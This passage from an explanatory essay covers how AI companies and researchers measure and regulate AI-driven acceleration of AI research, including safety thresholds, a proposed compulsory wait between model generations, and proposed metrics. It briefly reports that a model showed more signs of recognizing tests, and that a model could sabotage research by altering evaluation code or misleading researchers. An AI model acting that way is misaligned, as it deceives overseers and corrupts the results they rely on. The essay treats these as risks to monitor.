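A reader of *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a list published in January 2026, takes this argument further. Takeoff may depend on some mental resource that people can hardly increase but AI one day can, such as the ability to form good theories from very few experiments. Measurements from before that day would be as little help in predicting the speed of takeoff as the number of years without COVID-19 was in predicting how fast the virus would spread. If a model fails to take off, that shows only that its own ability was not enough, and the next model's might be.

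The list's author replied that early in a takeoff, AI systems may work much like a very large human workforce. Low returns to human research would then make the compounding less likely to start. This is a good reason to measure returns now, but it applies only if the takeoff begins with systems like today's.

### The thresholds companies use

AI companies already have safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that call for stronger protections. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Toner and colleagues say that several companies include the ability to automate AI research among these abilities, and they describe the frameworks as "nascent".

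OpenAI's recent decisions show what evidence a company accepts. Its Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of risk, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. As thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports, the company decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that the related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not. It is the first model above that threshold that OpenAI has released to the public. Five tests informed the decision:

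- finding out why a failed OpenAI research experiment went wrong, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model, as in the NanoGPT speedrun
- improving a trained model on a given task with limited time and compute, in a shorter version of PostTrainBench
- competing in machine-learning contests, in a revised version of MLE-Bench

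All five tests are scaled down. The model does not choose its own research question in any of them, or improve a system that then does the next round of research. Such tests are better at detecting an ability than at ruling one out, so the finding about Astra is more solid than the finding that Sol falls short. OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. thezvi thinks the tests do not give a great picture on their own but are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

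After Astra met the threshold, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. One danger it describes is that a model could corrupt the research, for example by altering evaluation code or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such corruption would also undermine the next threshold decision, which depends on the same kind of results.

A company can keep a margin without an exact measurement, as OpenAI did with cybersecurity. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened security before making a final decision and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new rules. For self-improvement, a company taking this approach would act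 unless tests could show that a model was below the threshold. Small tests are poor at showing this, so the company would often act early.

When a company tests also matters. OpenAI requires evaluations before it deploys a model, according to Help Net Security, but a model can start speeding up research as soon as the company's staff have it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Some of their reasons were commercial, since a released model also helps competitors, and serving the public uses chips that could be used for research. Other researchers pointed out that companies need revenue and investors, which pushes them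 to release their models.

Outsiders see only part of the evidence about internal use. METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because of its own AI, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language article citing TechCrunch. The company withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons. Anthropic also has one framework for California's AI transparency law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats this as a sign that companies can satisfy a legal requirement on paper and make their real decisions elsewhere.

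### A compulsory wait between generations

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would change the timing of tests. According to Diario TI's summary, the leading companies would assess their risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, instead of only at release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.

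Amodei also wants to limit the speed of self-improvement. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the wait is meant to give researchers more time to test for safety and improve security.

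In the growth models, this would set a minimum length for each round of improvement. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could complete at most four to six rounds a year, however fast its AI researchers became. Ord's result implies that growth could then no longer reach infinity in a finite time. It could still be very fast, because the wait does not limit the gain per round. Five rounds that each doubled ability would multiply it by 32, and five tenfold gains would multiply it by 100,000.

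Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the wait a "control rod". The wait is closer to the delayed neutrons in the Chicago reactor, because it makes each round longer without changing the gain per round. A control rod reduces the gain itself by absorbing neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones.

The wait would help most in a smooth, fast takeoff. In the example at the start, the company needs two months to analyze its tests and respond, so a 60-day wait gives it just enough time before the new model speeds up the research. It would also give testers time to find out whether a new model could take over the last human steps. The wait might not apply to a new kind of AI, because the law would cover only frontier companies, and on Byrnes's estimates a much smaller company could afford to train such a system.

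How well the wait works would also depend on how "much more capable" is defined, because a company might avoid it by building a series of models that are each only a little better than the last. Amodei proposes that a qualified agency set the ability levels above which regulators could block a model whose safety had not kept up, but he doesn't say what those levels should be.

Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. The wait is also shorter than the month the company in the example needs for analysis alone.

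Critics doubt that anyone could enforce a speed limit. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express piece about an earlier essay of Amodei's, points out that arms-control treaties capped missiles because satellites could count them. A data center that is training its successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to checking from a distance, which is presumably why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. But thezvi thinks the companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, to protect their intellectual property.

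Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same problem about Anthropic's voluntary measures. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14 days. Even a company acting in good faith would find this hard to decide, because a better way to detect errors in an agent's work, for instance, makes the agent both safer and more useful.

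Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, objects that slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei rejects a full stop because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He says American models are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two or three waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed companies by its full length, but they would keep working with their older models, so the actual delay should be shorter.

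### What researchers propose to watch

With or without a law, testers need to know what to measure between tests. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that together track how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people still understand and control the research as well as they need to.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; its scores compared with those of people and of people working with AI; how often oversight systems catch a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given ability |
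| Surveys | Researchers' AI use and estimated productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Work records | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-made work with defects; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company figures | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

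No single metric is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is more worrying than either change alone. For detecting a sudden jump in progress caused by removing a bottleneck, the most useful metrics are probably the records of researchers' time and the list of what AI may do without approval. They would show which steps still need people and when the company stops requiring human involvement.

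Several of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But a total could hide a takeoff at one company. If one of five equally large companies sped up its research tenfold and the others did not change, the industry average would rise only 2.8-fold.

Toner and colleagues sort their indicators by how early they give warning. Benchmarks can give early warning, because a model can do a task before companies rely on it for that task, but they leave out much of what real research involves. Company data describe real research but tend to lag. For example, a company might stop hiring junior engineers only after AI had made much of their work unnecessary.

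Three of their indicators are especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, how fast training methods improve, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. They also suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and by people. A rising share for AI would show that managers had begun to trust its research judgment, which is its weakest ability in outside tests.

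Toner and colleagues also propose measuring whether models need fewer examples to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated. If models do need fewer, a takeoff could spread quickly from AI research to other fields.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for the data their growth model needs. The three biggest gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies; how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI to do research; and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. If that spending is growing quickly, estimates that count only staff and experiments understate the growth of research effort and overstate the returns to research.

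Companies could publish their total research spending and an index of the prices they pay without revealing the details. Outsiders could then divide spending by the price index to work out how much research effort had grown. If spending rose 50 percent and prices fell 10 percent, for example, research effort would have risen by about two thirds.

Most of what the public knows still comes from what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues found that the first transparency laws do little to reveal how automated AI research has become. But strict reporting rules could backfire if company lawyers began to restrict what staff now tell governments informally. Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on regulatory "red lines", but almost all favored more transparency.

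### Evidence that fits both sides

More data may not end the disagreement between people who expect a rapid takeoff and people who expect a plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that each side can explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected a plateau saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected a takeoff blamed poor software tools and thought the problem would disappear once the tools improved. When AI automates more tasks, the takeoff side sees progress that will speed up the automation of the rest, while the plateau side replies that these were the easy tasks and that AI is only approaching the hard ones sooner.

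Both replies can be reasonable, which makes the problem hard to fix by collecting more of the same data. It would help if each side said in advance which results would change its mind. The January 2026 list does this for one side by grading possible evidence for a software-only takeoff:

- The strongest evidence would include progress that keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit, or a good randomized study showing that gains from research labor compound.
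- Large contributions from researchers with little compute, or small-scale methods that work well on large models, would be strong evidence that chips are not a bottleneck.
- If a company with fewer chips than its rivals keeps up through talent, that would be medium-strength evidence.
- Large gains from AI coding tools would be weak evidence, because research judgment will probably be the main limit once AI does all the coding.

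By this standard, the code figures that companies publish are weak evidence, and the studies of optimizers are stronger evidence, though their results conflict. The author expects fairly decisive evidence by 2030. That may be too late, since OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Researchers at Epoch AI want to use experiments to get evidence sooner. The effects of compute and talent are hard to separate in past data, because companies tend to give the most chips to their most promising projects. If experimenters assigned compute budgets at random, they could compare how much progress similar researchers made with different amounts. If eight times the compute doubled the progress, the elasticity would be log 2 / log 8, or one third, about half the value Epoch assumed in its estimate for OpenAI. Holding the supply of chips constant would then cut the returns to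 research by a third instead of two thirds.

AI agents would make such a study much cheaper, since experimenters could run hundreds of identical copies with different budgets. They could also run larger versions of the ignition test alongside it. The Epoch researchers also propose scaling studies like those described earlier, and experiments that separate gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms. If better data explained most past progress, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

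One reader of the proposal struggled to see what such experiments would add to existing machine-learning research. The reader would rather study the real tasks AI would have to take over and the obstacles to doing so, such as learning from few examples, handling unfamiliar situations and continuing to learn on the job. Progress on those obstacles might reveal more about a coming jump than a precise elasticity would, but it would not show whether the gains compound.

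The Epoch researchers warn that an experiment gives the wrong forecast if the growth model behind it is wrong, and that only a few companies could afford to extend a scaling study to the largest training runs.
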